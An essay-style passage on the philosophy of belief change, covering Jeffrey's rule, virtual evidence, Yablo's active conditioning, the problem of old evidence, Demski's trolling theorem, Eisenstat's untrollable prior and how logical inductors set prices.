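A standard Bayesian has a good answer to the burglar alarm example. "My neighbour phones" is an ordinary proposition, so the owner can conditionalize on it, and he gets 3.5 percent again. He only needs to know how much more likely the call is when the alarm has gone off than when it hasn't, because the call's absolute probability cancels out. On this view, virtual evidence is shorthand for conditionalizing on an unstated proposition.

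A theorem from Diaconis and Zabell's 1982 paper determines how far this reply extends. Take any change from old credences to new, and ask whether the old credences could be part of a richer set that includes some further proposition e, such that conditionalizing on e produces the new ones. As Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, states the result, this is possible exactly when there is a fixed number B, at least 1, such that

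P_new(w) ≤ B × P_old(w)

for every state w, where a state is a complete description of one way things might be. If there are only finitely many states, the condition reduces to the requirement that no state goes from credence zero to a positive credence.

The draper's cloth illustrates the construction, with the three colours as the states. The largest ratio of new credence to old is 0.70/0.30, for green, so B can be 7/3. We add a proposition e that is certain if the cloth is green, and has a probability of about 0.357 if it is blue and 0.054 if it is violet. Each of these probabilities is the colour's ratio of new to old credence, divided by 7/3. Under the old credences, the probability of e is 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.357 + 0.40 × 0.054, or about 0.43, and conditionalizing on e gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The condition is necessary because no probability can exceed one. If there were infinitely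 many states and the ratios grew without limit, no B would be large enough to scale them all down to one or less.

The theorem proves that a suitable e exists, but it does not help the draper decide what to think about the cloth. In the example, the likelihoods for e came from the credences he had after looking. Someone who actually conditionalizes starts with likelihoods and uses them to find his new credences. The owner of the burglar alarm can do this because he had some idea in advance of how reliable his neighbour is. The draper would need a prior credence for exactly how this cloth would look in this candlelight. Diaconis and Zabell themselves called assigning prior probabilities to many kinds of sensory experience "forced, unrealistic, or impossible".

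Lewis accepted that ordinary people may need Jeffrey's method, but he considered it second best. In a passage Huttegger quotes, he says that his own advice is for a "severely idealized, superhuman subject" who is never mistaken about the evidence, and that Jeffrey's is for a fallible one. Timothy Williamson is more critical, and Huttegger reads him as treating the lack of evidence propositions as a serious and perhaps fatal defect in Jeffrey's approach. Huttegger thinks the theorem softens both criticisms, because a person who updates by Jeffrey's rule can have an ideal counterpart with a richer language who conditionalizes and ends up with the same credences. Skyrms had suggested something similar in 1984 about a probabilistic automaton. Its engineer sees its credences shift without any proposition to account for the change, but the automaton may be conditionalizing in its machine language,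 which the engineer can't access.

None of this shows that a rational person *must* have the richer language. If she doesn't have it, knowing that an ideal counterpart could conditionalize on some e that she can't express gives her no further guidance. The standard view explains the telephone call better, because there she starts from the likelihoods, but Jeffrey's account of the candlelight is more realistic.

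### Why the rule forbids almost nothing

The bettor's jump to a credence of 0.9 in Stewball violated rigidity, but it still counts as a Jeffrey update if the partition is fine enough. Her table had four entries, one for each combination of weather and result, and her credences in them went from 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. Each entry settles every proposition the table can express, so her credences given any single entry are all 1 or 0 and cannot change. For example, given that the track is wet *and* Stewball wins, her credence in a win was 1 before she looked and is still 1. Rigidity therefore holds on this partition, and Jeffrey's rule gives her new credence in a win by adding up her new credences in the entries where Stewball wins.

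The same is true of any change that raises no credence from zero. Any such change can also be written as virtual evidence, with the ratio of new to old credence in each state as the likelihood. The bettor's jump is virtual evidence of 9 to 1 for a Stewball win among the wet entries, and no evidence about the dry ones. The daily change in a logical inductor's credences can be described this way too, though it is calculated quite differently.

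A person who violates the rule on one partition therefore satisfies it on another. The rule constrains her only once she has decided, on other grounds, that her credences given the cells of some coarser partition should stay the same. Jeffrey denied that rigidity always holds, and he regarded his rule as one legitimate way among others of changing one's mind. Bradley likewise describes both conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule as tools in what Jeffrey called the "art of judgment", not as valid rules of inference.

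### When rigidity fails

Bradley argues that people sometimes change a conditional credence directly, without learning any fact that would explain the change. Suppose the bettor watches Stewball walk round the paddock and comes to think better of his chances on a wet track, though she couldn't say why. Her credence in a win given a wet track goes from 0.5 to 0.7. Her credence in a wet track stays at 0.4, because she learns nothing about the weather from watching a horse. She can then use a formula that mirrors Jeffrey's, combining new conditional credences with old credences in the cells. Her credence in a win given a dry track is still 1/6, so her overall credence in a win goes from 0.3 to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1/6, or 0.38.

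He also argues that a change in one belief can give a person grounds for changing her conditional credences. Suppose the bettor's 0.5 was an average: she thought Stewball had a 0.8 chance on a damp track and 0.2 on a boggy one, and that a wet track was equally likely to be either. Before dawn she hears heavy rain. She becomes 90 percent sure the track is wet, and she now thinks a wet track is four times as likely to be boggy as damp. If she used Jeffrey's rule with the cells "wet" and "dry", her credence in a win would rise to about 0.47. But the rain also gave her reason to lower her credence that Stewball would win on a wet track. With the cells "damp", "boggy" and "dry", her credence in a win is about 0.30, almost the same as before the rain.

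The bettor changed her mind about *how* the track was likely to be wet as well as about whether it was. Such changes are the subject of Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, which proposes a rule called active conditioning. His main example involves three fair coins, tossed by Al, Betty and Cleo. An onlooker learns for certain that Al's coin or Betty's, or both, landed heads, but she can learn this in different ways:

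| How she learns it | Al's and Betty's both heads | All three heads |
|---|---|---|
| A sign says that those two did not both land tails | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| She sees one of the two land heads, but cannot tell whose it is | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| She twice sees a coin lying heads up, and it may be the same coin both times | 3/4 | 3/8 |

The figures in the last row assume that, judging by what she saw, each coin has a 3/4 chance of being one that she saw. Conditionalizing on "Al's coin or Betty's landed heads" gives the figures in the first row however she learned it. In the other two cases, she becomes just as certain of that proposition, but her credences conditional on it change, so the update is not rigid.

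Yablo's rule averages over the facts that the observation may have shown her. For each one, it multiplies her new credence that the observation showed exactly that fact by her old credence in H on the supposition that it did, then adds the products. In the last case, there is a 1/4 chance that she saw only Al's coin, a 1/4 chance that she saw only Betty's, and a 1/2 chance that she saw both. The chance of three heads is 1/4 if she saw only one coin and 1/2 if she saw both, so her new credence in three heads is 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/4, or 3/8.

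The standard reply is that she learned more than the proposition about Al and Betty, and should conditionalize on everything she learned. This works well in the second case, where she learned that the coin on the left landed heads, and conditionalizing on that gives 1/2 for two heads without any new rule. Yablo thinks the reply becomes a "wish list" in more complicated cases. To reach 3/4 in the last case by conditionalization, she would need a proposition describing how the coins looked and how long passed between her two glimpses, along with prior credences conditional on that proposition. Restricting conditionalization to evidence that gives no hint of how the proposition came to be true would not help, because she would already have to know the right credences to tell whether the evidence gave such a hint.

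Yablo extends the argument to sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances. A doctor says that an ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to "sprained", so if the two injuries are independent, conditionalizing on the content of her statement leaves the patient's credence in a break at 0.5. Yablo's rule can raise it to 0.75 if the patient thinks it equally likely that the doctor detected a sprain alone or both injuries. The standard view can also allow for a rise, because the patient knows which words the doctor chose and can conditionalize on the fact that she mentioned a break at all. Yablo acknowledges this option but finds it unattractive.

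Active conditioning has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, applied to a partition of what the observation might have shown. The update is non-rigid with respect to the proposition about Al and Betty, but it keeps the onlooker's old conditional credences given each thing she might have seen. She must still supply new credences over that partition, and Yablo thinks she can usually get them from the observation itself, because people are better judges of what they seem to be looking at than of the facts behind it.

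## Changing one's mind by thinking

The woman who wondered about the 87,653rd digit of pi started by assigning a probability of 1/2 to its being even. The laws of probability forbid this, though it seems reasonable.

### Why coherence requires the answer in advance

Suppose that the digit is in fact even. This follows from the definition of pi by ordinary arithmetic, so there is no possible case in which 1 + 1 = 2 and the digit is odd. Whenever A entails B, B is true in every case where A is true, and perhaps in some others, so the third law of probability gives

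P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least as large as P(A). Garrabrant and colleagues let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B a true claim about the digit. A coherent person must be at least as sure of B as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she hasn't begun to calculate the digit. If the digit is odd, she must by the same reasoning give zero credence to its being even. A credence of 1/2 is therefore incoherent whether the digit is odd or even. The argument works for every theorem, because a theorem is true in all possible cases and so follows from any statement.

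Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Anyone who fails to meet it is open to a Dutch book. If the woman charges 50 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the digit is even, and it is even, she loses 50 cents in every possible case. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that his customer doesn't to make a Dutch book. They conclude that de Finetti's ban on Dutch books is implausibly strong.

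No computer could obey it either. A program whose credences were coherent with Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, would give credence 1 to every sentence the axioms prove and 0 to every sentence they refute. It would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, but Demski points out in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that no program can do that for all of them.

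The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for reasoners with limited time. Hacking proposed another in 1967. One way to weaken the standard is to require P(B) to be at least P(A) only once the person has proved that A entails B. This allows even odds on the digit, but it also allows an unfounded credence of 0.99 that the digit is a 9. It gives no guidance on what to believe before the proof is found.

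### Knowing the rule without knowing the result

Defenders of the standard view argued that once someone writes down a rule for changing her mind, she and the bookmaker can both work out in advance what she will believe. The woman has such a rule. She plans to run a program overnight that computes a digit of pi, and to believe whatever it prints. She wrote the program and understands every line of it, but in the evening she can't say whether she will wake up certain that the digit is even or odd. She can find out only by doing the calculation, and by then she will already have changed her mind.

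Lewis's bookmaker can't learn the bettor's morning credence by reading the program either. If he runs the program in the evening, he can buy a contract on the right answer for 50 cents and collect a dollar. But he profits because he has done a calculation that she hasn't, which doesn't show that her rule is bad. The usual condition that bookmakers use no information the bettor lacks is hard to apply here, because both have all the facts that determine the digit, yet only one knows what it is. Demski prefers to limit how much computing a bookmaker may do, which is how logical induction restricts its traders.

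Such cases lead Demski to allow what he calls fluid updates, changes of credence that need not be rigid and that the agent could not foresee. In his examples, someone can decide today that if little green men landed in her yard, she would believe she was hallucinating, but not what she would think if she were shown a convincing proof that P = NP, a claim in computer science that most experts believe is false. She would have to study the proof first.

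The example of the digit of pi is a weaker argument for fluid updates than it first appears. In the evening, the woman can list what the program might print and knows what she would believe in each case, so she has a plan to conditionalize on the printout. The only obstacle is that she cannot coherently be uncertain about what the program will print. The most promising defence of the standard view allows this uncertainty and leaves the rest unchanged.

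### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

That defence came out of a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915, Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained a peculiarity in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known about the peculiarity for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesians seem unable to explain why this counted in the theory's favour. Let T be the theory and E the fact about Mercury. Einstein was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1 and

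P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T).

Conditionalizing on E therefore leaves his credence in T where it was. This is the problem of old evidence.

Daniel Garber replied in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that Einstein became more confident in T because he discovered that it *entails* E. A logically omniscient physicist could not have made this discovery, because he would have known what the theory entailed as soon as he thought of it. Glymour's conclusion would be correct for such a physicist, and for someone who had designed the theory to fit Mercury's orbit and knew all along that it did. Einstein was neither, so an account of how people learn from observation also has to explain how they learn logical truths. Garber also thought it absurd to treat ignorance of logic as a special kind of failing. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above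 a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

Garber considered two ways for a Bayesian to learn that T entails E. In one, which he called the evolving probability model, a person aims to become coherent eventually but need not be coherent yet. When she learns the entailment, she sets her credence in E given T to 1 and repairs her other credences as best she can. Garber rejected this model partly because it gives so little guidance. She can make the repairs in many ways, some of which raise her credence in T and some of which lower it. Logical induction also requires coherence only in the limit, but its ban on exploitation supplies some of the guidance Garber found lacking.

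In the other, she treats "T entails E" as one more proposition and conditionalizes on it. To make this possible, Garber takes a simple language and adds a new basic sentence, "A entails B", for every pair of sentences A and B. The laws of probability treat a basic sentence as they treat "Stewball wins", so its credence can be anything from 0 to 1. Garber adds one condition to give the new sentences some of their intended meaning:

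P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

A person who is certain of A and certain that A entails B must be certain of B. The same approach works for pi by treating "The program prints an even digit" as a basic sentence with credence 0.5. In the morning, the woman conditionalizes on that sentence or on its negation.

This is a strong answer to the radical probabilist, because it keeps coherence and conditionalization and weakens only the demand to know every logical truth. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), describes Garber's theory as one of "limited logical omniscience", since the person must still recognize every truth that depends only on words like "and", "or" and "not". With 300 basic sentences, checking such a truth by listing every combination of true and false would take 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

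Eells's main complaint is that Garber gives little argument for the claim that learning "T entails E" should *raise* the credence in T. Garber shows that a person can be uncertain whether T entails E, but that alone does not make the discovery good news for T. Consider a physicist who is certain of E and has these credences:

| | T entails E | T does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.05 | 0.25 |
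| T is false | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Her credence in T is 0.30. If she learns that T entails E, it falls to 0.05 / 0.40, or 0.125. Her credences are coherent and obey Garber's condition, which holds automatically for this pair of sentences once E is certain. Something else must explain why her credences are unreasonable. Jeffrey worked on this problem in a paper that also appeared in 1983, so he contributed to both the conservative and the radical solutions.

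Philosophers still disagree about whether the step can be completed. In 2015, Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, offered new versions that also cover theories that explain the evidence without entailing it. Kinney argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), rejects the approach and argues that classical Bayesianism can solve the problem of old evidence without it. If Howson is right, Bayesians don't need Garber's new sentences to explain how old evidence supports Einstein's theory, but they still need something like them to represent uncertainty about a digit of pi.

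### How to mislead a mathematician with true theorems

Once a person can have credences in mathematical sentences and conditionalize on proofs, it starts to matter who chooses the proofs. Demski asked what would happen if a "troll" chose them, somebody who never lies but shows a mathematician only the theorems that suit him. He found that the troll could make her believe almost anything for a while. The simplest version of the result, whose proof is mainly Garrabrant's, makes three assumptions about her credences in the sentences of arithmetic:

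1. A program can compute them.
2. They are coherent as far as the logic of "and", "or" and "not" is concerned.
3. No theorem of Peano arithmetic has credence zero.

Suppose a reasoner conditionalizes on each theorem as a troll proves it to her. Then for any sentence *x* in which her credence is strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can find a series of theorems that drives that credence as low or as high as he likes.

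The proof relies on the fact that no program can sort the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Suppose she gave every theorem *t* a credence above one half, given *x*. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so she would give every refutable sentence a credence below one half, given *x*. A program could then sort the two kinds by computing her credences and checking whether each was above one half. Since this is impossible, P(*t* | *x*) is at most one half for some theorem *t*.

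The troll finds such a theorem but, instead of showing it to her, proves "if *x*, then *t*", which is also a theorem because *t* is true whether or not *x* is. It rules out only the cases in which *x* is true and *t* is false. Those cases contained at least half of her credence in *x*, and she loses none of her credence in not-*x*, so the odds on *x* fall by at least half. For example, if she gave a credence of 0.25 to each of the four combinations of *x* and *t*, ruling one out lowers her credence in *x* from 1/2 to 1/3.

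Her new credences still satisfy all three assumptions, so the troll can look for another theorem and repeat the trick. Ten such steps would lower her credence in *x* from 1/2 to less than 1/1000. To raise her credence in *x*, he uses the same trick on not-*x*. He can keep reversing direction as long as her credence stays strictly between 0 and 1.

Her reaction to each proof makes some sense, since a mathematician may reasonably become less confident in an axiom when she learns that it has a bizarre consequence. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, which implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. But the troll's consequences look surprising only because he hides that they are true anyway.

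Demski also proved a version for a mathematician who conditionalizes on "*t* is provable" instead of on *t* itself, and who accepts that whatever is provable is true. The troll can lower her credence in *x* if she is uncertain whether not-*x* is provable, and raise it if she is uncertain whether *x* is provable. Demski showed that some sentences meet both conditions however many theorems she has seen. The troll can therefore repeatedly move her credence in such a sentence arbitrarily close to 0 and arbitrarily close to 1. Demski came to doubt some of this version's assumptions in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (June 2016), but Garrabrant's simpler result does not depend on them.

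### How much the result matters

Demski argues that the troll can also manipulate credences in sentences that will be proved or refuted later. The mathematician might be almost certain that a conjecture is false until the day somebody proves it. The troll would therefore be a problem even if it hardly mattered what anyone believes about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, which are the only ones subject to endless swings.

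Trolls of this kind are rare, and Demski is more concerned that mathematicians might be "trolling themselves". People choose which proofs to look for, and the theorem does not settle whether an innocent choice could mislead as much as a malicious one. He has since said that even an ordinary stream of proofs would keep moving such a reasoner's credences up and down significantly. The theorem does not prove this, because it covers only proofs that someone selects for a purpose.

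The mathematician could defend herself by expecting the troll to show her evidence against *x* and discounting it. Similarly, if a friend shows you only red balls from a pit of mixed colours, you learn little about the mixture once you know that he is picking out the red ones. Demski at first said he had not managed to model this idea. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (May 2016), he argued that the defence fails in his setting, and that a troll could succeed with theorems that have much less effect on her credences. A troll that can reduce the odds of *x* by only one percent at a time will still halve them in 69 steps.

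She could also stop conditionalizing on proofs, but this too has a drawback. Demski argues that before she sees a proof, conditionalizing on it looks best by her present credences, for much the same reason that Greaves and Wallace gave for observations. A mathematician who followed some other rule would therefore want to change herself into one who conditionalizes, which would make her easier to troll.

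### Eisenstat's prior

Two years later, Sam Eisenstat found a way for a Bayesian to avoid being trolled. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (January 2018), which Demski adapted from Eisenstat's notes, describes the construction. Every sentence has a fixed positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. A hypothetical process endlessly draws sentences at random according to these weights, adding each one to a list unless it contradicts the sentences already there by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The prior credence in a sentence is the probability that it ever appears on the list.

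Demski had used a similar construction before. Eisenstat's new idea was to read the list as the order in which the mathematician will learn things. When she sees a proof of *t*, she conditionalizes on "*t* is the next sentence on the list", which contains more information than *t* alone. In Garrabrant's proof, "if *x*, then *t*" was certain to be true if *x* was false, which is why it counted so heavily against *x*. But even if *x* is false, this sentence is not certain to come *next*.

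As long as *x* is undecided, it could be the next sentence on the list, with probability at least its weight. Her credence in *x* therefore never falls below the weight of *x*, and by the same argument it never rises above 1 minus the weight of not-*x*. Eisenstat also proved that her credences converge to limits that depend only on which sentences she eventually sees, not on their order. If she eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limits are coherent with its axioms. A program can compute the prior to any desired accuracy.

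The protection is weak for most sentences. In a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a March 2018 account of the same result, a reader pointed out that only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given threshold, because the weights add up to 1. For instance, fewer than 100 can have a weight above 0.01. For almost all the others, the bound allows a troll to move her credence back and forth between 1 and 99 percent, though not forever.

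Demski considers the prior a poor model of mathematical reasoning. It checks for contradictions but was not designed to find patterns. Suppose the mathematician has seen proofs that each of the first thousand even numbers above 2 is the sum of two primes. When the next sentence is drawn, the claim that the following even number is also such a sum has the same weight relative to its negation as it had at the start. A human mathematician would have learned something from the thousand cases.

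Demski believes that any prior that avoids trolling will have similar faults. He has argued for this, but nobody has proved that a Bayesian who learns from proofs must either be open to trolling or fail to notice patterns. The trolling theorem covers only people who conditionalize on the theorems themselves or on their provability, and Eisenstat's prior shows that conditionalizing on something richer can avoid the problem. Demski had also hoped for a prior that could be trolled only by someone with more computing power than the mathematician. He thought this unlikely but did not rule it out.

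## The logical induction criterion and how it sets new beliefs

Hacking in 1967 and Eells in 1990 wanted a weaker ban on Dutch books than de Finetti's, so that a person with limited time to think could obey it. Garrabrant and colleagues found one by limiting how long the bookmaker may think and by asking how much he can win in the long run.

### Tickets, proofs and traders

In logical induction, every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a ticket that works like de Finetti's one-dollar contract. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence and must buy or sell tickets at that price. These prices are its credences. A market is the infinite sequence of daily price lists, and some program must be able to compute it.

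In the known algorithm, each day's list contains finitely many sentences, and every other sentence has a price of zero. The reasoner has to write down its prices to separate what it already believes from what it could work out.

Theorems come from a separate program, the deductive process. Each day it issues a finite set of sentences that includes all those from the day before. In the standard example, the set for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's task is to set good prices on sentences long before their proofs arrive.

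A trader is also a program. Each day it produces a strategy that gives the number of tickets to buy or sell as a function of all the prices up to and including that day's. A simple strategy is to buy whichever of A and "not not A" is cheaper and sell the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the price difference in dollars. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a ticket on A, sells a tenth of a ticket on "not not A", and makes one cent whether or not A is true.

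Traders must meet two conditions. A trader must compute its strategy for day *n* in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also be continuous in the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in what it buys.

Judging a trader requires valuing its tickets before anybody knows which sentences are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every plausible world. A world labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on a given day if it respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and labels as true every sentence proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

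Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and that a trader buys one ticket a day. Until a proof arrives on day 10, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader is down by as much as $4.50. The proof rules out those worlds, and from then on the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains have no limit.

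A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion.

Valuing tickets in plausible worlds also lets traders profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, for five dollars in all. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the tickets are worth at least ten dollars. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid out only on proof, its prices would just predict which sentences have proofs. If neither A nor "not A" had a proof, tickets on both would be worthless, so their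 prices would not need to add up to one dollar.

### Which bookmakers count

Under this criterion, a trader cannot exploit a reasoner by knowing a single digit of pi. A trader with the 87,653rd digit written into its program can buy tickets on that digit at 50 cents until the proof arrives and the price rises, but its profit is finite. To exploit the reasoner, it would have to win on one digit after another, which requires an efficient method of finding digits. If such a method exists, it is fair to expect the reasoner to learn it.

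The criterion limits how long a trader may compute, but not what it knows. This replaces the condition that a bookmaker use no information the bettor lacks, which was hard to apply to calculations. The exact limit is a matter of choice, and in their shorter paper Garrabrant and colleagues call polynomial time "not crucial to the definition". A tighter limit admits fewer traders, which allows a reasoner that runs faster but misses more patterns.

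A trader also no longer needs a guaranteed profit to exploit the market. Take a sentence A that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, and suppose its price tends to zero. A trader with one dollar buys a ticket when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. Together the tickets cost less than a dollar. Since nobody ever refutes A, there is always a plausible world in which A is true and every ticket pays, and the number of tickets grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, even though there is always another plausible world in which it loses everything it has spent. So under the criterion, the price of A cannot tend to zero. A similar trader who sells tickets prevents it from tending to one.

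The criterion is thus weaker than de Finetti's ban on sure losses in two ways and stronger in another. It allows a sure loss if the loss is finite, or if no efficient trader could find the bets. But it forbids giving an efficient trader even the possibility of unlimited gain at limited risk. This stronger requirement needs a different defence from Ramsey's. The bookie who sold Stewball and Molly at inconsistent prices valued the same thing in two ways, but someone who keeps lowering her price for tickets on A need not do that. Her fault is that she is approaching certainty that A is false without a proof to support it.

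### Where tomorrow's prices come from

The criterion applies to an endless sequence of price lists and contains no formula for the next one. Garrabrant and colleagues supply a method in their proof that logical inductors exist. Each day their algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the traders admitted so far and scales down any order that could push a trader below its budget in some plausible world.
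2. It adds the orders together, as if a single large trader had placed them. More traders join every day, so each efficient trader is eventually included.
3. It searches for prices at which this combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

The prices it finds are the reasoner's new beliefs.

A toy market with one sentence, priced at *p*, and two traders illustrates the last step. The first trader wants to buy 2(0.8 − *p*) tickets and the second wants to buy 0.5 − *p*, where a negative number means selling. On the first day their demands balance at a price of 0.70, where the first trader buys 0.2 of a ticket and the second sells 0.2.

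| | Total demand | New price |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 2(0.8 − *p*) + (0.5 − *p*) | 0.70 |
| Second day: the first trader's stake has halved | (0.8 − *p*) + (0.5 − *p*) | 0.65 |
| Third day: a proof of the sentence arrives | (0.8 − *p*) + (0.5 − *p*) + 4 | 1 |

The reasoner receives no new theorem on the second day. But the first trader has put half its money into tickets on an unrelated sentence, and because those tickets may turn out to be worthless, it can stake only half as much on this one. The price falls to 0.65, so the reasoner has become less confident of the sentence without learning any new proposition.

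On the third day a proof arrives, and a third trader offers to buy four tickets at any price, as it does for every proven sentence. Total demand is now positive even at one dollar, so the price rises to one dollar and stops there. The algorithm needs no separate rule for learning a theorem, because traders who buy tickets on proven sentences push the price up.

With many sentences the search is harder, since a trader may base its order for one sentence on the price of another. One procedure raises each price by the number of tickets the combined trader would buy, lowers it by the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If this procedure is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the combined trader makes no trade, buys tickets for a full dollar each, or gives them away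 for nothing. It cannot profit from any of these trades, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, because otherwise a trader could be right at every price. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would always be right, and it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must have zero demand at some price in between, and the algorithm can choose that price.

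A computer may not be able to write down the balancing prices exactly. The algorithm therefore tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one at which the combined trader would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* in any world. Over any number of days, these limits add up to less than a dollar, so the combined trader never exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues construct the combined trader so that it would exploit any market that some efficient trader exploits. Therefore, no efficient trader exploits this market.

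The algorithm also bears on the Bayesian's earlier rejoinder that anyone with a written rule for changing her mind has a plan that a bookmaker can read. The algorithm is a written rule that determines every future price, but a bookmaker would have to run it to learn those prices, and efficient traders don't have the time. If one of them could compute each day's prices, it could look up the price of a sentence that claims its own price is below 50 cents, and would then know whether the sentence was true. It would make at least 50 cents on every ticket, and could repeat this with new sentences as often as it liked. The logical induction criterion rules out such unlimited profit, so no logical inductor can be this easy to predict.

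### Why it does not help to call this conditioning

A drop in credence from 0.70 to 0.65 can be written as virtual evidence. The odds fall from 7:3 to 13:7, so the likelihood ratio is 39:49. A defender of the standard view might say that the reasoner conditionalized on something with that ratio, although the reasoner had no sentence to express it.

However, the ratio comes from the new price. The owner of the burglar alarm had his ratio before he worked out his new credence. In the toy market, the reasoner must balance the traders' demands to find the price of 0.65 before it can calculate the ratio of 39 to 49. That price is already its new belief, so the ratio doesn't help the reasoner find it.

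Demski rejects conditioning on the demands, even though they exist before the prices do, because the same demands can balance at more than one set of prices. Suppose that the only trader in another toy market follows the crowd, with a demand of *p* − 0.5 at price *p*. At a price of 0.5 it does nothing. At a price of 1 it buys half a ticket for its full value of 50 cents, and at a price of 0 it sells half a ticket for nothing. It cannot profit at any of these prices, and the algorithm's search order decides which one becomes the new credence. A reasoner that conditionalized on the demands would be uncertain which price the search would reach. To get the right result, it would have to conditionalize on the outcome of the search, which is the new credence itself.

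Virtual evidence cannot describe every change, even after the fact, because it cannot raise a credence from zero. The algorithm gives a price of zero to sentences it has not reached yet and may raise that price later.

This argument is about one algorithm, and the criterion does not require finding prices by this kind of search. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their way of updating beliefs is "not very transparent" and leave open the possibility of a more principled account of how a single inference should change a credence. A Bayesian can hope that such an account will start with the likelihoods, as in the burglar alarm example.

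### What is left for conditional credence

Logical inductors still have conditional credences, which come from applying the ratio formula to their prices. These prices may be incoherent for a while, so the ratio can exceed one. For example, a reasoner that has not yet learned that "H and E" implies E might price "H and E" at 0.12 and E at 0.01, which gives a ratio of 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap conditional prices at one.

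Despite such lapses, "Logical Induction" proves that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence E always produces another logical inductor. If each day's prices are replaced with that day's prices given E, the new sequence of prices is a logical inductor for the original axioms plus E. The result also holds for an efficiently generated list of sentences, if each day's prices are conditional on one more sentence from the list. A reasoner that starts with only logic could therefore be conditioned on the axioms of Peano arithmetic and, by the standard of the criterion, would be as good at arithmetic as a reasoner built for it.

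The theorem resembles conditionalization, but it does not determine what the reasoner will believe tomorrow. Suppose that today the price of E is 0.5 and the price of "H and E" is 0.4, so the price of H given E is 0.8. Tomorrow a proof of E arrives, the algorithm balances the traders' demands again, and the price of H becomes 0.6. The theorem allows this. It concerns two sequences, the reasoner's actual prices and its prices given E, and both are logical inductors for the same theory once E has a proof. The two sequences must agree in the limit, because the price of E tends to one, but they can differ on any particular day.

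Lewis's bettor planned the same move, from 0.8 to 0.6, and it cost her ten cents. A trader who could foresee the change would also make ten cents from it, but a single gain like this is not exploitation. If the reasoner departed from its conditional prices in the same way for one pair of sentences after another, and an efficient trader could foresee each departure, the trader could repeat Lewis's bets indefinitely. The criterion therefore forbids departures from conditionalization that are both persistent and foreseeable. Lewis's argument was also strong only against foreseeable departures, but the criterion allows a single one.

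### An objection: no single change of mind breaks the rule

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices on day 23 are changed to zero, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2". A trader can place only a finite order that day, so its extra profit is finite too. The same is true of any finite number of days, so a reasoner could fill its first million price lists with nonsense and still meet the criterion if it did well afterwards.

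No single change of belief violates the logical induction criterion, and neither does any series of changes short enough to fit into a human life. This is a serious problem for a theory of rational belief change. It means the criterion doesn't provide the answer it seemed to offer Jeffrey's critics, who asked how one change of mind could be better than another without a general rule. For example, the criterion would allow the bettor's credence in Stewball to jump from 0.3 to 0.9 for no reason, which conditionalization rules out.

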